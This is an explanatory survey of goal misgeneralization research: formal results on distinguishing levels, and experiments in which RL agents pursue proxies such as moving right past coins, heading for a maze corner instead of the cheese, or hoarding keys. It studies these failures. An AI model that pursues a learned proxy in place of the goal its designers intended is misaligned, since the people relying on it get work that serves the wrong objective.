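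The board with all four pieces off target is non-distinguishing for "move as many different pieces as possible", since any policy that moves all four also solves it. On the other 15 boards, moving all four pieces scores 0, while the best possible score is 1. The shortfall must exceed C, so these boards are C-distinguishing only when C is below 1.

The training boards are non-distinguishing for the proxy "finish quickly" until an exit button is added. With the button, returns range from −0.9 to 0.6, so an agent that pursues this proxy has a regret of 0.7, or about 0.47 of the range. If we rescale returns to run from 0 to 1, a board with an exit is C-distinguishing for any C below about 0.47.

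The classification depends on the proxy as well as the board. Suppose the proxy were "move at least three different pieces". On the board with all four off target, an agent could satisfy this by moving three pieces and leaving the board unsolved, or by moving all four and solving it. The board is therefore a distinguishing level for this proxy, even though some agents that pursue the proxy would solve it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say "possibly" distinguishing for this reason. Training on such a board discourages only the agents that stop at three pieces.

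A shortfall from the best possible return is also a limited measure of harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out that it can't distinguish outcomes that are merely suboptimal from outcomes worse than having no agent, and proposes the value without an agent as a baseline. An agent that moves every piece has a shortfall of 1 on all 15 distinguishing boards. Fourteen of these boards start unsolved and stay unsolved, but the other starts with every piece on target, and the agent undoes that solution.

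### How a proxy can survive near-perfect training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the distribution shift by α, the share of C-distinguishing levels in training, and β, the larger share in deployment. The other levels are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is an α close to 0 and a β close to 1, because an agent that follows the proxy then rarely loses reward in training but nearly always does in deployment. In the original four-piece example, α is 0, and β is 15/16 if all 16 boards are equally likely in deployment.

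Training rarely finds the best possible policy, so they also allow for a small error, ε. They assume training might produce any policy whose average return in training is within ε of the best possible. Their Theorem 1 states that if returns lie between 0 and 1 and α is no larger than ε, then at least one of these policies is optimal for the proxy in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best return on the intended goal.

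The proof constructs such a policy. On each distinguishing level, choose a proxy-optimal behaviour that falls more than C short on the intended goal, which must exist by definition. On every other level, choose any proxy-optimal behaviour. In training, the policy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels, because whatever is optimal for the proxy there is optimal for the intended goal too. On the remaining share α, it can lose at most 1 per level. Its average loss is therefore at most α, which is no more than ε:

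training return ≥ best training return − α ≥ best training return − ε.

In deployment, the policy loses more than C on a share β of the levels, so

deployment return < best deployment return − βC.

If 2 percent of the puzzle's training boards are distinguishing, an agent that moves every piece solves the other 98 percent and scores 0.98, while a perfect solver scores 1. This agent is an acceptable result if training tolerates an error of 0.02 or more. In deployment, where 15 of the 16 boards are distinguishing, it scores 1/16, or 0.0625. Its gap from a perfect solver is 0.9375, which is larger than βC for any C below 1, as the theorem requires. The theorem also includes discounting, which this example leaves out. With discounting, a four-move solution would be worth somewhat less than 1, and C would have to be smaller on boards that take several moves to solve.

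The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. The set of acceptable policies also contains the perfect solver, and the proof doesn't show that training is more likely to find one than the other. The set also contains policies unrelated to a proxy. For example, an agent that solves the usual board and sits still on all the others also scores 0.98, because the half of the proof about training holds whatever the policy does on the rare levels. We can't conclude that an agent will pursue the proxy on those levels, instead of freezing or behaving at random, without knowing something about how networks learn.

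The theorem also doesn't give a safe number of distinguishing levels. Suppose α rises to 0.05, spread evenly over the 15 other boards, while ε stays at 0.02. An agent that always moves every piece scores 0.95, which is no longer acceptable. But an agent could solve every board with at most two pieces off target and still move all four pieces when three are off. It would fail on only 4 of the 15 rarer boards and score about 0.987 in training, which is acceptable, but it would fail on a quarter of the boards in deployment.

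ε depends on how long training runs and how well it works rather than being set directly, so the share of distinguishing levels needed has to be found by experiment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that standard training needed about 10 percent in two maze environments but about 1 percent in a third. In theory, training to minimize worst-case regret instead of maximizing average return removes the gap.

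A proxy can survive training because it is rarely penalized, but also because pursuing it usually helps the agent earn reward. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a grid world to collect apples, worth +1 each, and avoid monsters, with a reward of −1 for each contact. The agent could also pick up shields, which earned nothing but destroyed a monster on collision. Monsters were almost always present during the 25-step episodes, so shields were useful. The agent received rewards for apples and never for shields, so it had the information to tell that apples were the goal and shields a means. But an agent that always preferred shields would still have done well in training, so the agent could have learned to treat shields as a goal.

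### What makes them separate

The simplest change that makes a proxy diverge from the reward is a new starting position. The rules and types of object stay the same, but the designer moves the coin away from the wall, puts the gap on the left, or starts some pieces on target.

Two cues that always occurred together in training may also separate. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, so colour and shape predicted reward equally well. They then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Unlike in the moved-coin case, the training reward doesn't determine what the agent should do, because neither object is a yellow line. Langosco and colleagues call going to the gem a failure only if the designer meant the agent to collect lines. Until the designer decides on the goal, we can't say whether such a maze is a distinguishing level.

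New actions and new ending rules change what the agent can do with the board or how long it has, but leave the board itself the same. The exit button is one example. Another is the grid world with the monsters, where Shah and colleagues changed only the time limit. When they ran the agent for 200 steps instead of 25, it often destroyed all the monsters early on, after which shields were useless. It kept collecting shields anyway and got fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes, though it did not ignore apples altogether. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced a world without monsters and behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

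Pursuing a proxy can become a waste of time when a different resource becomes scarce. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze with keys and chests, rewarding it only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were the bottleneck and nearly every key led to a reward. When they reversed the proportions, half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Unlike moving the coin, this change leaves the proxy causally connected to the reward, because a key still opens a chest as long as an unopened one remains.

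The agent can also create the scarcity itself, as the tree-chopping agent did. In that experiment, Shah and colleagues made trees grow back faster when more were standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent cut down every tree.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how badly things can go when a means takes the place of an end. In this case the reward itself is wrong, so the failure is not goal misgeneralization. The example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, a means with a reward of −1 per step, and an end with a large reward. The agent must pass through the means to reach the end, then returns to the common state and usually stays there for a long time.

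Suppose the end is worth 20 and the agent gets out of the common state on only 1 step in 100. A round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. If the designer mistakenly gives the means a reward of +1 instead of −1, a round trip earns about 0.21 per step, while staying at the means forever earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst average possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens with any fixed degree of mixing between means and end, however slight, if the end is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit.

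Designers can make this mistake without noticing. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy, and common methods of learning rewards from human choices don't distinguish wanting to be healthy from liking vegetables. The theorem covers only the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect trouble wherever a valuable end is hard to repeat and an unrewarding means is easy to repeat. An agent that learned to value keys under a correct reward would probably do worst in the same conditions, with many keys in easy reach and few chests.

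Stronger optimisation can make a proxy and the reward diverge even when the levels stay the same. An agent that tries to move all four pieces but fumbles each one a quarter of the time would solve 10.5 percent of boards with three pieces off target, by luck. If an upgrade stopped the fumbling, the agent would pursue the same goal more competently and solve none of these boards. Evaluating the clumsy version would therefore underestimate how far the proxy and the reward diverge.

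All these triggers involve something that stayed fixed in training, and there is no complete list of such things. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Because she usually met her friends in restaurants, it might have learned to book restaurants rather than follow her preferences, and it would keep booking them when she wanted video calls. No designer would have thought to include a pandemic in training. Many of the examples that Shah and colleagues collected were built to produce the failure, so they are little evidence of how common it is. Shah and colleagues suggest measuring what fraction of fixed features lead to goal misgeneralization when changed.

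## Why would training settle on the proxy rather than the intended goal?

A reinforcement learning algorithm uses only the agent's observations, actions and rewards. If heading for the right-hand wall and heading for the gap take the same moves on every training board, more training on those boards gives the algorithm no basis for favouring either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that a few levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal may not be enough to change this. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends mostly on inductive bias. They expect that proxies will often be easier to learn because they rely on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback.

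### Simpler features

The clearest evidence on simple features comes from image classification. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on pictures of simple objects in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the correct label perfectly. They then tested them on pictures that mixed the cues, such as an object with the colour of one class and the shape of another. All three types of network relied mainly on colour. In two of them, colour predicted the networks' answers almost perfectly, while the other cues did no better than chance. The ranking of cues was much the same across ten runs with different starting values, and when the researchers removed colour, size took its place.

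Scimeca and colleagues explain this by the number of ways a network can implement each rule. Many settings of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, produce the same behaviour. Rules with short descriptions correspond to far more settings than rules with long ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule.

The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* applies a similar idea to goals. If a model has three parameters, a goal that fixes one of them leaves a plane of possible settings, while a goal that fixes two leaves only a line, which a search is less likely to find. By this reasoning, training should be more likely to find "go to the end of the level" than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level". The post presents this as a guess and reports no experiments. One commenter suggested that the order in which a network learns things might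 matter more.

Which rule is simpler also depends on what the agent observes. Suppose each piece in the four-piece puzzle lights up permanently once the agent moves it, and the targets are only faint outlines. On boards where every piece starts off target, "move an unlit piece" and "move a piece that is off target" lead to the same solution, but the lights are easier to detect. If the pieces didn't light up and the targets were bold, the intended rule would probably be simpler, because an agent following the proxy would have to remember which pieces it had moved.

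The agent's mistakes can also make the two rules earn different rewards during training. If the agent moves a piece twice, the piece is lit but still off target, so only the intended rule can solve the board, if enough moves remain. With nine moves, the agent has time to recover, and the reward favours the intended rule. With four moves, the mistake makes the board unsolvable, so both rules score 0. Even with nine moves, these mistakes become rarer as the agent improves.

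### More frequent feedback

A proxy may also be easier to learn because the agent can make progress on it more often. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) distinguish the fitness function, which measures how well an agent does over its whole life, from the reward function the agent learns from. They then search for the reward function that leads to the highest expected fitness, and this may differ from the fitness function. Langosco and colleagues cite this work for the observation that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more true reward if they learn from a proxy. They compare this with evolution, which selects for reproductive success but produced people who care more about food and love than about maximising their descendants.

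Animals also pursue activities that bring no immediate benefit. Singh and colleagues mention monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without external reward, and hungry rats that explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating. They argue that evolution probably made exploration rewarding in itself because exploring had helped animals reproduce.

The comparison with a puzzle solver is imperfect because the puzzle solver gets no separate reward for the proxy. But many training methods use a second network, called a critic, to predict future reward, and they reinforce actions that raise the prediction. In the maze with keys and chests, a critic could learn to predict more reward as soon as the agent picked up a key. Training would then reinforce key collection even before the agent opened a chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest this more frequent feedback as one possible reason their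 agent learned to collect keys, but they did not test it separately.

### Features that crowd out others

What a network learns early can slow or prevent later learning. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases where a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. In one of its calculations, a feature appeared in only one class, so it identified that class with certainty. Yet given an input containing only that feature, the network would be at most 72 percent confident in the correct class.

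Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, analyse the effect in classifiers trained with cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of error. For two classes, the loss on one example is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the strength of the network's output in favour of the correct class. The size of the push towards a better answer is

1/(1 + eᵐ),

which equals the probability the network still gives to the wrong class. This is 0.5 for an undecided network but only 0.01 for one that is 99 percent confident. If colour alone has made the network that confident, the example pushes it to learn about shape only a fiftieth as hard as at the start.

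Pezeshki and colleagues prove that, for two linked features in a simplified, very wide network, strengthening the dominant feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. In a small demonstration, they shifted two groups of points slightly so that a straight line could barely separate them. The network then relied mainly on horizontal position and ignored vertical position. Neither longer training nor several standard changes to the network or training method corrected this. This tendency can help if the dominant feature remains reliable, because it keeps the network from fitting less relevant details.

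These results concern classifiers, but a similar effect is plausible in reinforcement learning. An agent that already solves nearly every training board by heading right seldom does better or worse than expected, so training does little to change its policy.

### The yellow gem and the red line

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the agent was then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102), not counting cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. This suggests it had learned to look for the colour instead of the shape.

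In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a problem with this comparison. The environment shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line completely invisible about half the time, but the gem only 20 percent of the time. The agent may therefore have gone to the gem in many of the trials because it couldn't see the line.

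The researchers built a simpler maze, always five squares by five, with clearly visible objects in pure colours. Training an agent took 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000. The first agent again preferred the yellow gem. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the network's starting values and the training levels it gets. Most of these agents remained skilful and strongly preferred the gem to the red line, but several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line.

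Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that those agents had learned a different part of the colour, rather than the shape. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A yellow object appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find it from either. To an agent that relies on the green grid, a green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training. An agent that relies on the red grid can detect the yellow gem but not the green line.

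To test this explanation, the researchers trained another 100 agents with plain black backgrounds. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, these agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the two lines accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line. This supports the explanation but leaves much of the variation unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about both colour and shape.

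Another result fits less well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to find a red line on a black background, where only the red grid showed the target. They expected this to remove the ambiguity, but the agents split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. The researchers say they can't explain this.

### Preferences across 276 pairs of objects

Brown and Young studied a wider range of goals and asked whether an agent's training history predicts which objects it will pursue. They used mazes of eight by eight squares and 12 training goals, which combined three colours (red, blue and black) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). They trained one agent on each goal, then trained copies of each agent on every red or black goal, which produced another 96 agents. For a later part of the study, they added 190 agents that had trained with an irrelevant object in the maze.

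To test the agents, the researchers added a new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any. The agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects, so they could have behaved inconsistently, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

In fact, a single ranking described their choices well. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, using the Elo system from chess. The predicted probability of choosing A over B is

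1/(1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400)),

so an object with a lead of 200 points should win about 76 percent of the time. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. The scores identified the more frequently chosen object 89.73 percent of the time, excluding near-ties.

On average, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour, and the cross had the strongest effect. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest effect of the features used in training goals. But the pattern varied with the goal. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond had a strong preference for red objects and a much weaker one for diamonds.

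Goals from the first stage of training often persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross learned to value crosses but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more important and limited what the agent learned about the rest of the second goal. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more strongly, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. This is consistent with gradient starvation, because an agent that already goes to red objects can earn much of the reward without learning the new shape.

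### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young's "latent policy gradient" model imitates this process with ten numbers per agent in place of the 4.8 million parameters of the real network. It gives each object a value,

v = φ · Sw,

where φ lists the object's colour and shape, w contains the ten numbers, and S is a table that sets how strongly each feature is learned and how much learning one affects another. When only the goal is present, the model predicts that the agent reaches it with probability p = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). During each stage of simulated training, it changes w in proportion to

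(1 − τv) × p(1 − p) × Sᵀφ.

The last factor limits the change to a direction set by the goal's features, so much of what the agent learned about other features remains. The middle factor shrinks as the agent becomes reliable, much as the gradient does in gradient starvation. Learning stops when the goal's value, v, reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so v ends at about 1.43, and the agent reaches the goal with about 81 percent probability.

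With Brown and Young's published parameters, training on a red cross raises its value in the model by 2.81, from −1.38 to 1.43. A blue cross gets about 63 percent of this increase and ends at 0.57, while a red diamond gets 29 percent and ends at −0.94. If the maze contains both the blue cross and the red diamond, the probability of reaching each one first is proportional to eᵛ, where v is the object's value, and reaching neither has a weight of 1. The model therefore predicts that the agent will reach the blue cross first in 56 percent of episodes, the red diamond first in 12 percent, and neither in 32 percent.

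The same calculation shows how an earlier goal can limit later learning. If the agent trains on a red diamond first, the value of the red cross is already about −0.04 when the second stage begins. That value then has to rise by only 1.47, about half as much as it would without the earlier training, so the agent learns less about crosses.

Brown and Young measured the model's error as the average KL divergence, which is how far predicted probabilities are from observed ones, where 0 is a perfect match.

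| Method | Error on all the data |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 |
| Model using only the last training goal | 0.204 |
| Model ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 |
| Full model | 0.151 |
| Separate scores fitted to each agent's observed choices | 0.092 |

The full model did almost as well on training histories left out of the fitting, with an error of 0.153. When Brown and Young fitted it only to single-stage agents, it also predicted the preferences of two-stage agents, although the error rose to 0.185. It identified the object an agent reached more often in 87.7 percent of clear cases. This fell to 79.0 percent when Brown and Young ignored episodes in which the agent reached neither object, so some of the model's accuracy comes from predicting when an agent will fail to reach anything.

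The full model differs only slightly from the one that ignores order, which suggests that order explains little of the overall variation, although it matters when successive goals share a feature. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. An agent that valued red crosses but no other red objects or crosses would not fit this assumption.

### Why colour won in one maze and shape in another

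Poor visibility explains part of the difference between the maze experiments, but not all of it. In the largest of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, each square was only two or three pixels wide in the image the agent received. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze, each square was about 13 pixels wide, not much smaller than the 16 pixels in Brown and Young's, yet most agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line.

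The objects were also different. Yellow appears in two of the three colour grids, while Brown and Young's red and blue each appear in only one. Their black objects were the same colour as the walls, which lowered the average for colour. The shapes mattered too. In the fitted model, the cross has a strength of 8.9 and the ring and plus about 6.1 each, compared with 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for the diamond. Shape is therefore stronger on average, but blue and red are both stronger than the diamond. A thin diagonal line might also be a weak shape, though Brown and Young did not test one.

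The networks also differed, and because each study used only one design, we can't tell how much the design contributed. Brown and Young attribute shape's advantage to the inductive biases of convolutional networks, a common type of image-processing network, and cite earlier work that found the same preference. But one of the networks that favoured colour in Scimeca and colleagues' experiment was also convolutional. So a general rule such as "networks prefer colour" or "networks prefer shape" is a poor way to predict which proxy an agent will learn.

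Predictions are more likely to be accurate if researchers first measure the strength of individual features using the same network and type of environment, as Brown and Young did. Even then, a prediction that holds for most training runs may fail for a particular one. Brown and Young used one random seed for each training history. They argue that the many similar combinations of goals partly make up for this, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing only the seed could reverse an agent's preference.

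Rare preferences are especially hard to detect. Among 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a white line, only one remained highly skilled and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If the true rate were 1 in 512, a researcher who trained ten agents would have about a 2 percent chance of seeing this preference.

A model of this kind also needs somebody to list the relevant features beforehand. Brown and Young could do this because they had built every object from a known colour and shape. For the sliding-block puzzle, a designer might list the position of the gap and the colour of the red block but overlook that every gap is on the right. In that case, the model could not predict that the agent will head for the right-hand wall.

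## What have experiments with game-playing and maze-solving agents shown?

Researchers can find out which of two things an agent has learned to pursue by moving one of them and leaving the rest of the level unchanged. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and Matthew Barnett each proposed a maze experiment of this kind. Koch and colleagues ran versions of both in 2021, along with a test in the video game CoinRun, and extended the work in the 2022 version of their paper, which lists Langosco first. The agents kept their skills on the changed levels but often pursued something other than the reward.

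### Two proposals from 2019

Hubinger imagined an agent that trains on small mazes in which a green arrow always marks the end. The test is a larger maze with the arrow somewhere other than the end. The agent might get lost, which would be a capability failure, or it might find the end as intended. If it went to the arrow instead, it would be using its maze-solving skill for the wrong goal.

He also worried that such a demonstration could be trivial. If a researcher deliberately makes two rewards identical in training, nobody should be very surprised when the agent follows the wrong one. He wanted an environment natural enough to suggest that the problem isn't confined to artificial cases, but simple enough for researchers to list the likely proxies and test for them. He guessed that agents would favour proxies that are easy to optimise and simple to describe in terms of what they observe.

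Barnett proposed the maze with keys and chests described earlier. Chests would be plentiful in training, so an agent heading for the next key would nearly always run into a chest and could do well by pursuing only keys. The test would use a much larger maze in which keys were plentiful instead, and collecting many of them would show that the agent could still navigate. Barnett also suggested comparing the agent with two hand-written programs, one that collects keys as well as possible and one that opens chests as well as possible, to see which it resembled more.

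### The coin that moved

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with levels they have not met before. The agent starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin, the only source of reward, lies at the far right, beyond fixed and moving obstacles. The episode ends when the agent takes the coin, hits an obstacle or reaches 1,000 steps. The coin's fixed position was part of the original game, so nobody built these training levels to produce a proxy objective, which partly addresses Hubinger's worry about artificial cases.

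Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps. They then tested it on new levels where the coin could be anywhere the agent could reach. They report that the agent generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but otherwise avoided the obstacles and continued to the end of the level.

The test levels had new layouts as well as moved coins, but the unfamiliar layouts are unlikely to explain the missed coins, because the agent still got past the obstacles. CoinRun is also easy enough by design that an agent with sufficient training learns a nearly optimal policy for all its levels.

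It is harder to say how often the agent takes a coin on purpose. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment while testing a company's proprietary remedy. An agent trained without the remedy got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels. For comparison, the paper also tested a simple program that moved or jumped to the right at random, whatever was on the screen. This program got the coin 55.50 percent of the time, because anything that keeps moving right will run into a lot of coins.

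The trained agent's lead of 3.63 percentage points is probably not due to chance, because with 50,000 levels the standard error of a percentage near 59 is about 0.2 points. But Armstrong and colleagues think the lead could come entirely from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. They saw the agent keep moving to the right, past the coin. In one episode it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it.

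The simple program is an imperfect comparison because it is less skilled than the agent and also doesn't seek the coin. Shah and colleagues made a better comparison by testing the same trained agent with the coin visible and with it invisible, which leaves its skill at running and jumping unchanged. The agent earned nearly identical rewards in both cases, so it probably just ran into the coins it collected on its way to the end of the level.

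Their replication also makes it less likely that the result depends on one training method. They used a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, trained ten agents with different random seeds, and tested each for 1,000 episodes. Their training levels came from a pool of nearly 100 million, about a thousand times as many as Koch and colleagues had. The coin was at the far right in all of them, so the additional levels gave the agents no more reason to prefer the coin to the end of the level.

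Some episodes are hard to classify as capability or goal failures. Koch and colleagues counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck, and a goal failure when it missed the coin and reached the end. Armstrong and colleagues show a level in which the agent stays on the left, away from a coin with monsters near it. An agent pursuing the coin could have jumped straight to it, because the episode would have ended before the monsters arrived, but an agent pursuing the far end had to get past them. By Koch and colleagues' criteria, this would be a capability failure, even though the agent may have got stuck because it had the wrong goal.

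The two groups' percentages also can't be compared directly. Armstrong and colleagues say that their score is quite different from the original, and that one of the original researchers confirmed that the baselines differ but considered the new scoring reasonable.

### How few moved coins it takes

Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin in a random place in 1, 2, 5 or 10 percent of the training levels. Goal failures became less common as this share rose, and 2 percent was enough for a large improvement.

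The agent would have lost very little reward by ignoring those coins. Armstrong and colleagues' agent missed about 41 percent of randomly placed coins. If a similar agent trained on a set of levels in which 2 percent had moved coins, it would lose about 0.02 × 0.41, or 0.8 percent, of the available reward. At 10 points per coin, that is an average of 0.08 points per episode. This estimate is rough because it combines numbers from two separate experiments, but it suggests that training can sometimes correct a proxy that reduces the agent's reward by less than 1 percent.

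Shah and colleagues instead let the coin appear anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the training levels, and the resulting agent went for coins anywhere in the test levels. It learned that the coin mattered more than the wall without training with coins on the left.

### The cheese in the corner

For their version of Hubinger's maze, Koch and colleagues put a piece of cheese in the top right corner of every training maze and rewarded the agent for reaching it. In the test, the cheese could be anywhere. The agent ignored it and went to the top right corner. It could not have been following a memorised route, because the program generated a different maze each time.

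Hubinger proposed a test in which the end of the maze was the goal and the arrow was the proxy. This experiment reversed those roles, making the visible object the goal and its usual place the proxy. An agent that preferred the usual place could have passed Hubinger's test, as long as the end of the maze stayed in the same corner. Passing one such test therefore doesn't show that an agent tends to learn what its designer intends.

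In the later version of the paper, Koch and colleagues also varied the size of the region where the cheese could appear during training, from 1 (always in the corner) to 16. The agent kept preferring the corner until the region was quite large. This result is less encouraging than the one from CoinRun, where Shah and colleagues needed to vary the coin's position over only a fifth of the level.

The layout of the levels may explain the difference. In CoinRun, an agent that runs right and takes any coin it comes close to will find most of the coins, so training only has to add a small detour. In a maze, an agent that heads for the top right and then looks for cheese nearby will do well as long as the cheese stays near that corner, but it will never come close to cheese at the end of a passage on the left. If this explanation is right, the designer should put some of the cheese far from its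 usual place, instead of gradually widening the area where it appears.

Koch and colleagues suggest that both agents learned their proxies because these were simple in terms of actions, such as moving as far right as possible. This explanation fits CoinRun better than the maze, where an agent often has to move left or down to reach the top right corner. Their third maze, with the yellow line and gem, removed position as a cue and left only colour and shape.

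### More keys than chests

In the first two experiments, an agent could earn the full reward by pursuing the proxy alone, but in the maze with keys and chests it also had to visit some chests. When keys were plentiful in the test, the agent still collected every key before opening the last chest. Koch and colleagues describe its behavioural objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

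The agent also occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the key icons in the top right corner of the screen, leaving chests unopened. These icons show the keys the agent is already carrying, so reaching them wouldn't help even an agent whose goal was to collect as many keys as possible. The agent seems instead to approach anything that looks like a key.

Unless time runs out, collecting extra keys only delays the agent's reward, because it can still open every chest afterwards. With Koch and colleagues' discount factor of 0.999, a detour of 50 steps before the last chest reduces the value of that chest by about 5 percent (0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95). Even if some training mazes had contained surplus keys, the reward would have only weakly discouraged the agent from collecting them. An agent that keeps trying to reach the keys on display, however, loses the whole reward for each chest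 it doesn't open.

Koch and colleagues report that the agent's average return was much lower on the test mazes than in training. This drop measures regret only if the agent can open the same number of chests in both kinds of maze, which would be true if the researchers just swapped the numbers of keys and chests. Barnett's two hand-written programs would give a clearer comparison. If the trained agent collected keys in nearly the same order as the key-collecting program and opened chests much later than the other program, its behaviour would be hard to explain as inefficient chest-hunting.

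Koch and colleagues call collecting keys an instrumental goal because the agent needs keys to open chests. This can be confusing, since in the terms of "Risks from Learned Optimization" the agent is closer to side-effect alignment, because collecting keys leads to opened chests but opening a chest does not produce more keys. Going right and going to the corner are also side-effect proxies, since each brings the agent to its reward. So none of the three experiments tested a proxy like "finish quickly", which the agent achieves by solving the task. Hubinger had expected such proxies to be harder to demonstrate because the agent would need to plan further ahead.

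### Moving right or moving to the wall?

An agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level might be aiming for the wall there or just moving right. An ordinary wall stops it in the same place either way. To tell these apart, Koch and colleagues changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it.

| What the agent pursues | Coin elsewhere, solid end wall | Coin elsewhere, end wall it can pass through |
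|---|---|---|
| The coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| The end wall | Goes to the wall | Stays at the wall or returns to it |
| Moving right | Goes to the wall | Goes through the wall and continues |

The agent reached the altered wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. This rules out the wall as this agent's target.

Koch and colleagues also examined the critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward. The critic shares its image-processing layers with the actor, the part that chooses moves, but the two have separate outputs. The critic affects what the actor learns during training, but the actor does not use the critic's predictions to choose moves. The two can therefore learn different things from the same levels.

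The researchers tested what the critic had learned using 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a visible coin and some without. The critic's predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. The researchers also calculated which parts of an image most affected the prediction, and found that the end wall affected it at least as much as the coin did. They caution that this second method cannot rule out a small effect of the coin.

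The critic had therefore learned a proxy too, but a different one from the actor's. When the agent approached a wall it could pass through, the critic's prediction was highest just before the agent reached the wall. The actor then moved on from the position the critic rated most highly. Koch and colleagues call the actor's objective "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

This could easily happen in training. If the critic's prediction rises as the agent nears the wall, training reinforces the moves to the right that brought it there. The agent never has to learn to stop, because the wall blocks it and the episode ends when it takes the coin, so "move right" and "move to the wall" lead to the same moves on every training level.

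Anyone who examined only the critic would have expected the agent to stay at the wall. Koch and colleagues point out that the actor could pursue the wrong objective even if the critic had learned to predict the true reward. The experiment does not show whether moving right is a goal for the actor or just a habit, since both would take it through the wall.

### Following the wrong partner

The agent that visited coloured spheres is a useful addition to these cases because nobody designed it to fail. Shah and colleagues took it from other researchers' work on agents that learn by watching others. The agent's expert partner could disappear partway through a training episode, so the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order of the spheres for the rest of the episode.

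Shah and colleagues tested the agent in arenas 32 metres square with five spheres and random obstacles, running each type of partner with 100 random seeds. The partner stayed throughout each test. The agent kept following even a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, and did worse than it would have by acting at random. Shah and colleagues would have wanted it to follow the partner at first, notice the penalties and then search for the right order itself.

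The expert partner had never led the agent to a wrong sphere in training, so the agent had no opportunity to learn when to stop following. The agent was also trained to predict the partner's position relative to itself. This didn't reward it for following, but it may have contributed by making the partner's position an especially easy feature for the policy to use. The experiment did not test that possibility separately.

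### Asking for the value of 6

The other example close to a puzzle involves simple algebra and Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Shah and colleagues gave the model a prompt with ten worked examples rather than training it for this task. In each example, a computer evaluates an expression with exactly two unknown letters, such as *j* + *o* − 6, by asking a user for the value of each letter and then giving the answer. The prompt also stated that the computer gives the value of the expression once it knows all the variables.

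They then tested expressions with zero, one, two or three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number, and measured how likely the model was to continue with a question or an answer. With one or three unknowns, it generally asked the right number of questions. With none, it tended to ask a needless question first. Given 6 + 2, for example, it asked "What's 6?" and, after the user replied with 6, correctly answered 8.

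Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering, because the model adjusted the number of questions when there were one or three unknowns. The examples in the prompt all began with a question, but a model that copied their format exactly would have asked two questions every time. The examples fitted this goal and the intended one equally well, but the description in the prompt fitted the intended one better.

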